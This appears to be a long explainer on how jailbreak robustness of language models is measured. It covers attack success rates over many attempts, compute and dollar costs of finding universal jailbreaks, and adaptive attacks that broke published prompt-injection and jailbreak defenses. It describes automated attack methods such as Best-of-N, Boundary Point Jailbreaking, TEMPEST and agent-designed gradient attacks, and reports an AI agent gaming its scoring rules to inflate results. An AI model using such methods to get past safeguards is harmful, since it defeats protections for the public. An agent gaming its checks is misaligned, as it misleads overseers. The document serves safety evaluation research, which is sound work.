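In an invented example, a company hosts a model on its website and also releases it as open weights. The hosted version has a filter for biological threats but none for fraud. An evaluator has 50 biology goals and 50 fraud goals, tries the same ten templates on each, and counts a goal as achieved if any template works. On the hosted version, the evaluator gets a useful answer for 2 biology goals and 40 fraud goals, but a complete, workable plan for only 15 of these 42. An attacker who downloads the weights and removes the refusal training gets a useful answer for 98 of the 100 goals.

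| Target | Goals | What counts as success | ASR |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Hosted product | Biology and fraud | One useful answer | 42% |
| Hosted product | Biology only | One useful answer | 4% |
| Hosted product | Biology and fraud | A complete plan | 15% |
| Downloaded weights | Biology and fraud | One useful answer | 98% |

The 4% score uses a different goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from the 42% score, the 15% score uses a different success criterion $s$, and the 98% score uses different conditions $\mathcal{C}$. The company could advertise 4% while a critic reports 98%, and both would be telling the truth. Because anyone can download the weights, the 98% score is the relevant one for a capable attacker, even if the company adds a filter to its website.

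### Guidance on stating the threat model

Standards bodies and government testers already recommend spelling out these assumptions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025). NIST classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. In separate draft guidance, NIST says the risk of misuse depends on the motivations and resources of the people involved and on how others build the model into products, as well as on the model.

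AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a five-step process in which developers state what their safeguards must prevent, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. AISI recommends that developers name the threat actors and any assumptions in the first step, before testing starts. It also distinguishes safeguards that stop users from getting harmful output, those that keep dangerous users out, and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time.

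Testing all of these together is often impractical. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by AISI and its collaborators, proposes testing the components separately and combining the results to estimate how much the safeguards slow an attacker down. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since the safeguards may differ. It also finds that current evaluations focus largely on the model and do not cover all the other safeguards, which include access controls and monitoring after release. If a test leaves those out, its ASR applies to an attacker who can keep trying without ever losing an account.

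## How does the number of attempts change the score?

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A safeguard that fails 1% of the time will stop most people who try once, but it may not stop someone who tries many times. Persistence eventually works if every harmful goal has a small chance of success on each attempt, but it doesn't help if a few goals always succeed and the rest never do.

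ASR@k is the attack success rate when the attacker gets up to $k$ attempts on the target model for each goal. The one-shot ASR is the case $k = 1$.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $k$ attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The probability of at least one success is therefore

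$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If $p$ is 1%, an attacker has a 9.6% chance of succeeding within 10 attempts and a 63% chance within 100. The chance passes 50% at the 69th attempt.

A test covers many goals, and some are harder than others. If goal $i$ has success probability $p_i$, the expected score over $n$ goals is

$$\text{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\,1-(1-p_i)^k\,\big]$$

The one-shot ASR is the average of the $p_i$. ASR@k for larger $k$ depends on how the $p_i$ vary across goals, so models with the same one-shot ASR can have very different scores after 100 attempts. The table compares three invented models, each with a one-shot ASR of 1%. In model A, every goal has a 1% chance per attempt. In model B, a tenth of the goals have a 10% chance and the rest have none. In model C, attempts always succeed on 1% of the goals and never on the rest.

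| Attempts per goal | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% | 1% |

Models A and C are the two extremes. For any $k$ above 1, each further increase in $p$ adds less to the chance of eventual success. So for a given one-shot ASR, ASR@k is highest when all goals are equally hard and lowest when each goal either always succeeds or never does. If one-shot ASR is 1%, ASR@100 can be anywhere from 1% to 63%.

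Which model is safest depends on what the attacker wants. Someone with one particular goal will probably get it from model A within 100 attempts but will almost certainly never get it from model C. Someone who would settle for any harmful answer, and picks a goal at random for each attempt, has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts against each of the three models. Feng and colleagues derive this case, in which every attempt has the same average 1% chance of success, however the model's failures are distributed.

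The formula requires independent attempts, and real attempts often share a cause of failure. Suppose one wording in ten always works for a certain goal and the others never do. Ten random wordings give the attacker a 65% chance, while sending one random wording ten times gives only 10%. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, therefore counts wordings and responses separately. With $N$ random variations of a request and $M$ responses to each, the probability that all attempts at a goal fail is

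$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_a\big[(1-p_a)^M\big]\Big)^N$$

where $p_a$ is the success probability of variation $a$. For a fixed total number of attempts, a new variation every time does at least as well as repeating old ones. Biroli finds that taking several responses per variation can still save the attacker computation.

A developer can also cut the attempts short. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure gets the account banned with probability $b$, the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban is

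$$\frac{p}{p+b-pb}$$

If $p$ is 1% and $b$ is 2%, that chance is about 34%, whereas an attacker who can try forever is almost certain to succeed. An attacker who can open new accounts gets another 34% chance with each one.

### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) showed how much an attacker can gain from repetition alone. The method makes small random changes to the letters and capitalization of a request, sends it, and repeats with new changes until a judge reports a success or the attempts run out. The attacker needs no access to the model's weights and no skill in writing prompts.

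The test used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the leading models, complied with one of them (0.6%) when each was asked once in plain form. The attack succeeded on 41% within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. Both models are long out of date, so the results are now useful mainly for showing how success grows with repeated attempts.

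If all the requests had been equally hard, a success rate of 41% after 100 attempts would have risen to practically 100% after 10,000. The measured 78% means that some requests were far harder than others, so Sonnet was somewhere between model A and model C.

Many of the successes were partly luck. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful prompt again, it produced a harmful response only about 20% of the time. Still, with 500 attempts, randomly changing the request achieved between 3.5 and 22 times as many goals as resending it unchanged.

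More attempts also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly reports a success for one harmless response in 1,000, a model that never does harm will have an ASR@1000 of about 63%. Hughes and colleagues therefore checked every reported jailbreak by hand. For some models, this introduced a smaller error that made the score too low, because the search had stopped at a false success and might have found a real one later.

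### Predicting many attempts from a few

Making 10,000 attempts on every goal is too expensive for routine testing. Hughes and colleagues found that the logarithm of the ASR followed an approximate power law in the number of attempts. They fitted a curve to the first 1,000 text attempts and predicted the ASR at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

Feng and colleagues proposed an explanation for this pattern and a way to predict from fewer attempts, which they call SABER. An evaluator makes $n$ attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and estimates how $p$ varies across goals. SABER describes that variation with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 that has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $k$,

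$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. The fraction is a constant, so $\alpha$ determines how quickly the score rises with more attempts. When $\alpha$ is small, many goals have a success probability very close to zero, so the score rises slowly.

The version that usually predicted best starts from the score the evaluator has already measured:

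$$\text{ASR@}k \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose an attacker achieves 60% of goals within 100 attempts. If $\alpha$ is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 80%, because making ten times as many attempts halves the share of goals not yet achieved. If $\alpha$ is 1, the same increase cuts that share to a tenth of its size, so the prediction is 96%.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The largest error was 6.05 points.

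A simpler method, which puts each goal's observed success rate into $1-(1-p)^k$, was off by 12.04 points on average. Its weakness is that it treats any goal with no observed successes as impossible. If a goal's true success probability is 0.5% per attempt, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts all fail, but a more than 99% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds.

SABER's accuracy depends on three assumptions: each goal has a fixed success probability, attempts are independent, and the probabilities follow a Beta distribution. Nine of the 12 combinations passed a statistical check of the last assumption. Feng and colleagues attribute the three failures to borderline results or to an excess of goals that almost always or almost never succeeded, as in model C.

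The basic formula would fail badly on model C. A Beta distribution contains no goals with a success probability of exactly zero, so the predicted score always approaches 100% as $k$ grows. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share $\pi$ of the goals is unbreakable:

$$\text{ASR@}k = (1-\pi)\left(1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,k^{-\alpha}\right)$$

The score then levels off at $1-\pi$. But $\pi$ is hard to estimate, because 100 failures in a row look the same whether a goal is impossible or has a one in 10,000 chance of success.

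Biroli disputes the Beta distribution. In his model, success probabilities across requests are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are then rarer than a Beta distribution implies, and the share of unachieved goals falls faster and faster with more attempts. A power law fitted to a small number of attempts would therefore underestimate the score for a large number. SABER's remaining errors do tend to be underestimates, and so did Hughes and colleagues' forecasts for the models that were easiest to break.

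Biroli fitted his model to 100 variations per request on small open-weight models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and extrapolated to 10,000 variations. Neither his model nor SABER has been tested on the largest commercial models. Both describe an attacker who repeats the same random process rather than changing method after failing.

### Comparing attacks at equal numbers of attempts

An attack with a lower one-shot ASR than another can overtake it as attempts accumulate. Feng and colleagues compared random spelling changes with ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that makes a harmful request more likely to succeed. Against GPT-4.1-mini, their fitted distributions imply a one-shot ASR of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the spelling changes. The spelling changes had the higher ASR by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts they reached 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

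He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, looked for such reversals among 11 attacks. They gave every attack the same number of target calls, counting each response from the target model as one call. They chose this unit because every attack on a hosted model has to make calls, anyone can count them, and developers already restrict them through usage limits and bans.

One reversal involved Best-of-N (BoN) and Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP). In TAP, a second language model writes prompts, analyzes the responses and develops the most promising prompts. Both attacks tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, comply with 200 HarmBench requests.

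| Target calls per goal | TAP | BoN |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 60.5% | 43.5% |
| 100 | 91.5% | 96.0% |

TAP would have looked like the stronger attack in a paper that stopped at five calls, but the weaker one in a paper that continued to 100. The result also depends on the target. Against GPT-4o, TAP still led after 100 calls, by 85.0% to 54.5%. He and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of ASR against the number of calls.

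Sophisticated attacks did not reliably beat simple ones. Averaged over five target models, BoN, a simple attack, achieved 81.3% of goals within 100 calls, more than six of the seven attacks that use a second model to write prompts. The exception, ReNeLLM, achieved 98.7% with an average of only 3.9 target calls. It rewrote each prompt repeatedly with its own model before sending anything to the target, so the number of target calls leaves out most of its work.

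He and colleagues count calls to the attacker's own model separately. No attack that relies on such a model did best on both counts at every success level.

### Counting computation instead

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, combine both kinds of work by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer carries out. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. They add up the operations used by the target, any model that writes prompts, and the judge. For an attack $\pi$ on a model $M$, the cost to 50% risk is

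$$C_{@0.5}(M,\pi)=\min_{\lambda}\big\{\,\bar C(M,\pi,\lambda) : \hat R(M,\pi,\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\big\}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the maximum number of attack steps, $\hat R$ is the share of goals achieved within that many steps, and $\bar C$ is the average computation spent per goal. The evaluator increases $\lambda$ until the attack achieves half the goals, then reports $\bar C$. If the attack never achieves half, the reported value is infinite, although here that means only that ten steps were not enough.

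The idea comes from cryptography, where the work factor of a system is the computation an attacker needs to break it. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible keys. An attacker could in principle break it by trying them all, but no one has enough computing power to do so. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that developers of language models should likewise aim to make attacks take more resources than realistic attackers have, which does not require perfect robustness.

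The comparison has limits. Cryptographers base a cipher's work factor on the most efficient attack found after years of public effort. The computation needed to reach 50% risk is measured for one chosen attack, and a better attack might need much less. The measured amounts are also tiny by cryptographic standards, usually between about $10^{13}$ and $5\times10^{14}$ operations per goal, which a modern data-center chip running at full speed can do in seconds.

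Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks on HarmBench. The gradient attack uses the model's weights to calculate which added text would make compliance more likely. In the rewriting attack, a second model revises the prompt after each failure. The template attack picks from eight ready-made ways to disguise the request. The table shows how many trillions of operations each attack took to reach 50% risk.

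| Model | Gradient | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tulu 3 8B, before further training | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| After preference training | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
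| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

The first four rows follow the open model Tulu 3 through its training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate good example responses. Preference training then teaches it to favor the better of two responses, and the final reinforcement learning rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. The model was hardest to break after supervised fine-tuning, when its ASR after ten template steps was 50%. That rose to 67% after preference training and 90% after reinforcement learning, which produced the version users would normally receive.

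The gradient attack took 20 times as many resources on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one, while the template attack took only 2.8 times as many. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that increasing a model's size protects it much more against attacks that need many resources than against those that need few.

Part of the twentyfold increase comes from model size, however. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so each step against it takes about 15 times as much compute even if it is equally easy to fool. After ten steps, the gradient attack succeeded on 99% of goals against the smallest model and 73% against the largest, so resistance did improve. For templates, the ASR fell only from 99% to 94%.

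Extra safety training also had mixed effects. A version of Qwen3 4B with this training took 43% more effort to break with the rewriting attack and 16% more with templates. But the gradient attack reached 50% risk on that version and never on the original.

### A price for finding a jailbreak

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard expresses robustness in dollars. It estimates what an attacker would pay to find a universal jailbreak.

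Timm and colleagues started with 67 building blocks, such as personas, encodings and false claims of authority, most of them adapted from public sources. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) built by hand.

To save money, they tested in three stages. A combination first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 goals in a domain, then on at least half of 24 new ones. They tested only the combinations that passed both stages on all 72 goals, and counted a combination as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

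| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The $58 and $278 figures are the amount spent on testing divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. For example, testing Gemini 3.1 Pro cost about $5,000 and found 18, or $278 per jailbreak.

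Timm and colleagues also made a more careful estimate for an attacker who needs only one universal jailbreak and wants to be sure that it works. This attacker tries each combination on 8 goals, gives up on it if fewer than half succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 attempts. The expected cost is

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\times\,\big[\,8+\bar s\,(103-8)\,\big]\times\frac{|V|}{\sum_v w_v}\times r$$

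Here $\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt and $\bar s$ is the share of combinations that pass the first screen, so the bracket is the expected number of attempts per combination. $|V|$ is the number of combinations in the pool, and $w_v$ is the probability that combination $v$ passes both tests. The ratio $|V| / \sum_{v \in V} w_v$ is the number of combinations the attacker should expect to try. The factor $r$ raises the cost when the successful combinations are near-copies, because the attacker then has fewer separate weaknesses to find.

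Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 5% of combinations pass the screen, 1 in 50 passes both tests, and $r$ is 2. The attacker makes 12.75 attempts per combination on average and expects to try 50 combinations, at a total cost of about $64.

The two methods can give quite different prices. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists a price of $24 for Grok 4.5's weakest domain, cyber, while the more careful estimate is $206. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the careful estimates run from $307 to $581 outside biology, so the claim that it broke for under $300 holds only for the simple average. The models ranked in the same order under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

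The $14,000 figure is a lower bound. When no combination succeeds, the sum in the formula is zero and the cost is infinite. Timm and colleagues replace the sum with 3, using the same rule of three that bounds a failure rate after a series of tests with no failures. The bound is $14,200 for every model and domain where they found no universal jailbreak, including biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it cannot show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust. It also depends heavily on the number of combinations tested, and a larger test with no successes would have raised it.

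The bound also applies only to an attacker who draws combinations at random from this pool. It does not cover adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the best-defended models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore calls the results "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

The price estimates for the weaker models have two other stated limits. The automated judges missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks in a human-labeled sample, so universal jailbreaks may be more common, and cheaper to find, than the results suggest. The estimates also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they may be too low for someone who would first have to build or obtain something similar.

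### What each unit hides

Some evaluators measure time instead. Davies reported that the time AISI needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although AISI still broke every system it tested. This measure includes the time experts spend thinking between attempts, which the other measures mostly leave out.

| Unit | Most useful for | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
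| Attempts | Hosted models with usage limits or bans | Work done before and between attempts |
| Computation | Attacks that run largely on the attacker's own machines | Human skill, and the risk of losing an account |
| Time | Comparing defenses against the same expert team | The team's size, experience and existing tools |
| Money | Asking which attackers could afford an attack | Anything left out of the bill, and changes in price |

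Converting one unit into another requires assumptions about the attacker. If a response takes 10 seconds, 10,000 attempts take 28 hours from one account but 17 minutes from 100 accounts at once. The computation and the bill for the responses are the same in both cases. FAR.AI's prices include the fees for using the models but not the wages of the red-teamer who chose the 500 expert combinations. That expertise made a large difference on Gemini 3.1 Pro, where 46% of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 1.8% of the random ones.

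Attackers can also share what they find. If one person spends $58 finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and shares it with 1,000 others, the search costs less than 6 cents per user. A Best-of-N attacker has much less to share, because a prompt that worked once usually fails the next time and every new goal needs its own search.

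## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defense?

A Best-of-N attacker repeats the same random procedure regardless of the defense. Other attackers study the defense and build an attack to get around it. Evaluators can imitate these attackers with an adaptive test, in which they use knowledge of the defense to design or revise attacks. Many instead run a static test, which replays a fixed set of attacks, often ones that worked on older models.

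Let $S$ be the fixed set of attack prompts, and let $A$ again be everything that attackers could submit, including $S$. Then

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{a\in S} h(a)\ \le\ \max_{a\in S} h(a)\ \le\ \max_{a\in A} h(a)$$

The left side is the expected score on a static test with one attempt per prompt, and the right side is worst-case risk. Worst-case risk is at least as high as the static score, but a low score puts no upper limit on it. For example, a filter that stores the 500 prompts in $S$ and blocks exact copies scores zero, but an attacker can defeat it by changing one word.

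Real defenses generalize better than that, but a static test can't measure how much better if the developer built the defense using the same attacks or similar ones. A static test also lets the developer respond to attacks that already exist, whereas after release the order is reversed and attackers can study the finished defense for as long as they like. Security engineers therefore usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a principle that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883.

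Many defenses for image classifiers have failed once attackers adapted to them. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine new defenses in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven relied on making the network's gradients useless to standard attacks. Attackers use gradients to find pixel changes that increase the loss, so these defenses stopped the attack algorithms without removing the adversarial examples. Attacks redesigned to avoid the problem broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini and other researchers advised anyone proposing a defense to test it with attacks designed for it. Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 more defenses in 2020, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

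### Twelve published defenses

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, argue that researchers had largely stopped following this advice when they turned to language models. Most tested their defenses against old attack prompts or general-purpose algorithms not adapted to the defense. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

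Some of the defenses target jailbreaks. Others target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as an email or a web page. Nasr and colleagues used four classes of attack:

- Gradient attacks search for better prompts using the model's weights.
- Reinforcement-learning attacks train a second language model to write prompts, rewarding it when they come closer to success.
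- Search attacks keep a pool of prompts and use a language model to vary the most promising ones.
- Human red-teaming took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants.

For each defense, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand.

| Kind of defense | Defenses tested | Result of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
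| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A secret check unknown to the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed every time, 95% for MELON |

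On static tests, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection. The much higher rates in the table come from the same benchmark, so the change in attacks explains the difference.

The training results match earlier results with images. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures did not protect it from new ones, and min-max training did better.

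Attacks on MELON show roughly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defense. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions anyway. A search attack given no information about this check still succeeded 76% of the time, by finding prompts that worked only in the first run. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attack a full description of MELON, the rate rose to 95%. Feedback from repeated attempts was therefore enough for most of the successes, and keeping the design secret would have prevented few of them.

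On a selected group of scenarios, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the human participants in all of them. The human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the algorithm. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the algorithm alone would have missed nearly a third of the weaknesses. With image classifiers, by contrast, algorithms that needed little compute had been far better than people at finding adversarial examples.

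Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computation because they wanted to know whether each defense could fail, rather than how much effort an attack would take. A defense that failed in their tests may still make attacks harder, and they say that filters can usefully stop unsophisticated attackers. They also used different benchmarks for different defenses, so the figures of 71% for PIGuard and 98% for RPO can't be used to rank the two. And they mostly tested each defense by itself, whereas a commercial product may combine several and close the accounts of people who keep triggering them.

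### How long experts need

AISI's jailbreak times for requests for help with biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading models released six months apart. The two times measure different kinds of work, since according to AISI, the expert broke the first model by finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second.

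A static test that included the public jailbreak would have caught the first model's weakness. If the second model had passed that test, the result would have been accurate for the attacks tested, but a reader might have concluded that the model was secure even though one expert could break it in about a working day.

AISI attributes the improvement to additional layers of protection, including new safety training, real-time monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. It expects a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack. Still, the roughly fortyfold increase comes from a single pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended areas of misuse. The figure measures only the time until the model complies, not whether its answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them.

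Davies calls the time needed to develop a jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". If someone publishes the jailbreak that took 7 hours to develop, then until the developer blocks it, the next attacker may need only minutes. Davies also reported that some developers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about 5 hours.

Later results suggest that experts can still break new models before release. The security website Penligent, summarizing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long agentic tasks. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

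### Attacks that run by themselves

Expert time is a less informative measure of a defense when software does the searching. UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in February 2026, describes an automated attack on the filters that screen prompts. The only feedback the attack needs is whether the filter blocked each attempt. It starts with easy, mostly harmless versions of a request and focuses on the ones the filter only just blocks or only just allows, because these show whether a small change has helped.

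The attack took about 800,000 queries and cost $210 to get past the filter on GPT-5's inputs. UK AISI then asked questions about biological misuse that the search had not used, and checked the answers for specific technical details. The average score was 75.6%. The attack also got past Constitutional Classifiers, an Anthropic filter system, for about $330. Human testers had fully defeated that system only once in more than 3,700 hours.

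The low prices do not include most of the work: UK AISI spent months developing the method, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with help. UK AISI's accounts were also exempt from bans. A filter that flagged only 1% of 800,000 queries would produce 8,000 flags, so an attacker would need 80 accounts if the developer closed each one after 100 flags. UK AISI therefore recommends monitoring for suspicious patterns across many queries, in addition to judging each query separately. Anthropic and OpenAI have both developed countermeasures to this attack.

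Other automated attackers hold a conversation with the target and change tactics when it refuses. Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, ran one such attack, TEMPEST, on ten models with the same 100 harmful goals. A language model held up to six conversations per goal, dropped the unpromising ones and chose among seven strategies based on how the target had resisted. The attack achieved 96% to 100% of the goals on six models and 42% to 78% on the other four.

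TEMPEST adapts to the target's responses, but nobody redesigned it for each model's defenses. An attacker who studied the version of Kimi K2 that reasons before it answers might therefore succeed more often than the 42% reported for it. The scores also depend on the judge. When Young compared the main judge with a second one on 500 conversations, the two agreed on 78.8%, and the main judge was more likely to label a response harmful. The same DeepSeek model was both the attacker and the main judge.

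### AI agents that invent attacks

Human researchers designed TEMPEST's strategies and Boundary Point Jailbreaking's search procedure. *Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to design attacks instead. The researchers gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published attack algorithms, their past results and a program for scoring new ones. The agent read the results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it on a computing cluster and used the outcome to plan the next version. It repeated this cycle, typically about 100 times, without human direction.

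The agent wrote search algorithms rather than jailbreak prompts. Each algorithm searches for a short string of text that makes a chosen output more likely, using gradients calculated from the target model's weights. An attacker can therefore use the method directly on open-weight models, but not on a model available only through a website.

The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if the model labeled a harmful message as safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The best published algorithm succeeded on 19 of the 40 (47.5%). The best algorithms from two runs of the agent succeeded on 30 and 32 (75% and 80%). Forty requests is a small sample, but the second run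 had no access to the first and arrived at a very different algorithm with a similar score. An attacker who fooled this model would still have to get harmful instructions from whatever model it protects.

In a second experiment, the agent worked on the artificial task of making three small models output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used the resulting algorithms, unchanged, for prompt injection against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. The best one succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the strongest published algorithm succeeded on 82% after conventional automatic tuning. This injection was easier than the kind Nasr and colleagues tested, since the attacker only had to make the model output one fixed word, but the agent had never worked on this model or on prompt injection.

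Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published ideas. When the researchers replaced the library with a single older algorithm, the agent did much worse, even though it could still search the internet. Late in one run, the agent began to game the test, for example by using longer strings than the rules allowed. Its reported scores improved dramatically, but the gains did not carry over to the requests the researchers had held back.

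*Claudini* treats its results as a lower bound on what research agents can do, and proposes that any new defense should at least survive attacks from such agents. This seems reasonable for defenses on open-weight models. For hosted products, an evaluator would need agents that can work without gradients and within the product's usage limits, and *Claudini* did not test agents under those conditions.

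### What an old score still means

The weights of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B did not change during the experiment, but the success rate of the best published algorithm for getting harmful messages past the model rose from 47.5% to 80%. The success rate of the best known attack on an unchanged model can only go up, because old attacks keep working while researchers add new ones.

An older robustness score therefore measures what a particular set of attacks, with a particular budget, could do on a particular date. If a defense held attackers to a 5% success rate in 2024, that result remains true of the attacks used then. It becomes less informative about the defense's current security as attacks improve, and cheap automated research could shorten the time it stays useful from years to months. Rerunning the old test on the old model would not reveal this change, because it would give 5% again.

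Scores for hosted models can also mislead in the opposite way, by improving too much. Developers train their models on known jailbreaks or add filters for them, and public attack sets may end up in the training data by accident. Attackers move on to methods that still work. Suppose attacks in a static set succeed at a rate $s$ on an old model, and equally good new attacks succeed at the same rate. An update then blocks a share $q$ of the successful attacks in the set, but only a share $g$ of the successful new ones. The two success rates become

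$$\text{ASR}_{\text{old set}} = s(1-q), \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{new attacks}} = s(1-g)$$

Suppose attacks succeed 60% of the time without the defense ($s$), and the defense stops 90% of the known attacks that would have succeeded ($q$) but only 10% of the new ones ($g$). The static score falls from 60% to 6%, which would be published as a tenfold improvement, but new attacks still succeed 54% of the time. When a defense works by some general principle, $g$ will be close to $q$ and the static score will be roughly right. Testing the defense against new attacks is the only way to tell which case applies.

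Nasr and colleagues say that defenses against which attacks almost never succeed on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Their 12 cases support this, although they chose the defenses rather than sampling them at random.

### Why evaluators keep static tests

A static test is cheap to run, and anyone with the same prompts, settings and judge can repeat it. It also detects the weaknesses that most people could exploit, since anyone with a search engine can find public jailbreaks. AISI found in 2025 that some recent systems were still vulnerable to these. FAR.AI's static attack set, for example, was enough to break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents a minimum standard for safeguards, which FAR.AI assembled entirely from defenses that developers already use.

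The result of an adaptive test depends on the tester. A successful attack shows that a defense has a real weakness, but a failed attack may mean either that the defense is strong or that the team was inexperienced, short of time or committed to the wrong approach. A developer that tests its own product also has little incentive to hire the people most likely to break it. Tests of monitors, the systems that watch what AI models do, face the same difficulty. A November 2026 case study by UK AISI found that the choice of attack policy can make such tests misleading.

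Two adaptive tests are hard to compare because their results depend on the attackers as well as the models. If one team needs 3 hours to break model A and another needs 6 hours to break model B, model B may be more secure or the second team may be slower. A static test removes this difference between attackers by using the same attacks on both models, but those attacks may be better suited to one model than the other.

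Automated attackers could make adaptive testing more repeatable. An evaluator can specify the attacking model, its starting library, the number of attempts and the computing budget. Another laboratory can then run the same procedure against a different defense. The prompts will differ each time, but the two *Claudini* runs suggest that the success rates may be similar. The procedure would still become outdated, though probably more slowly than a list of prompts, because it generates new attacks for each target.

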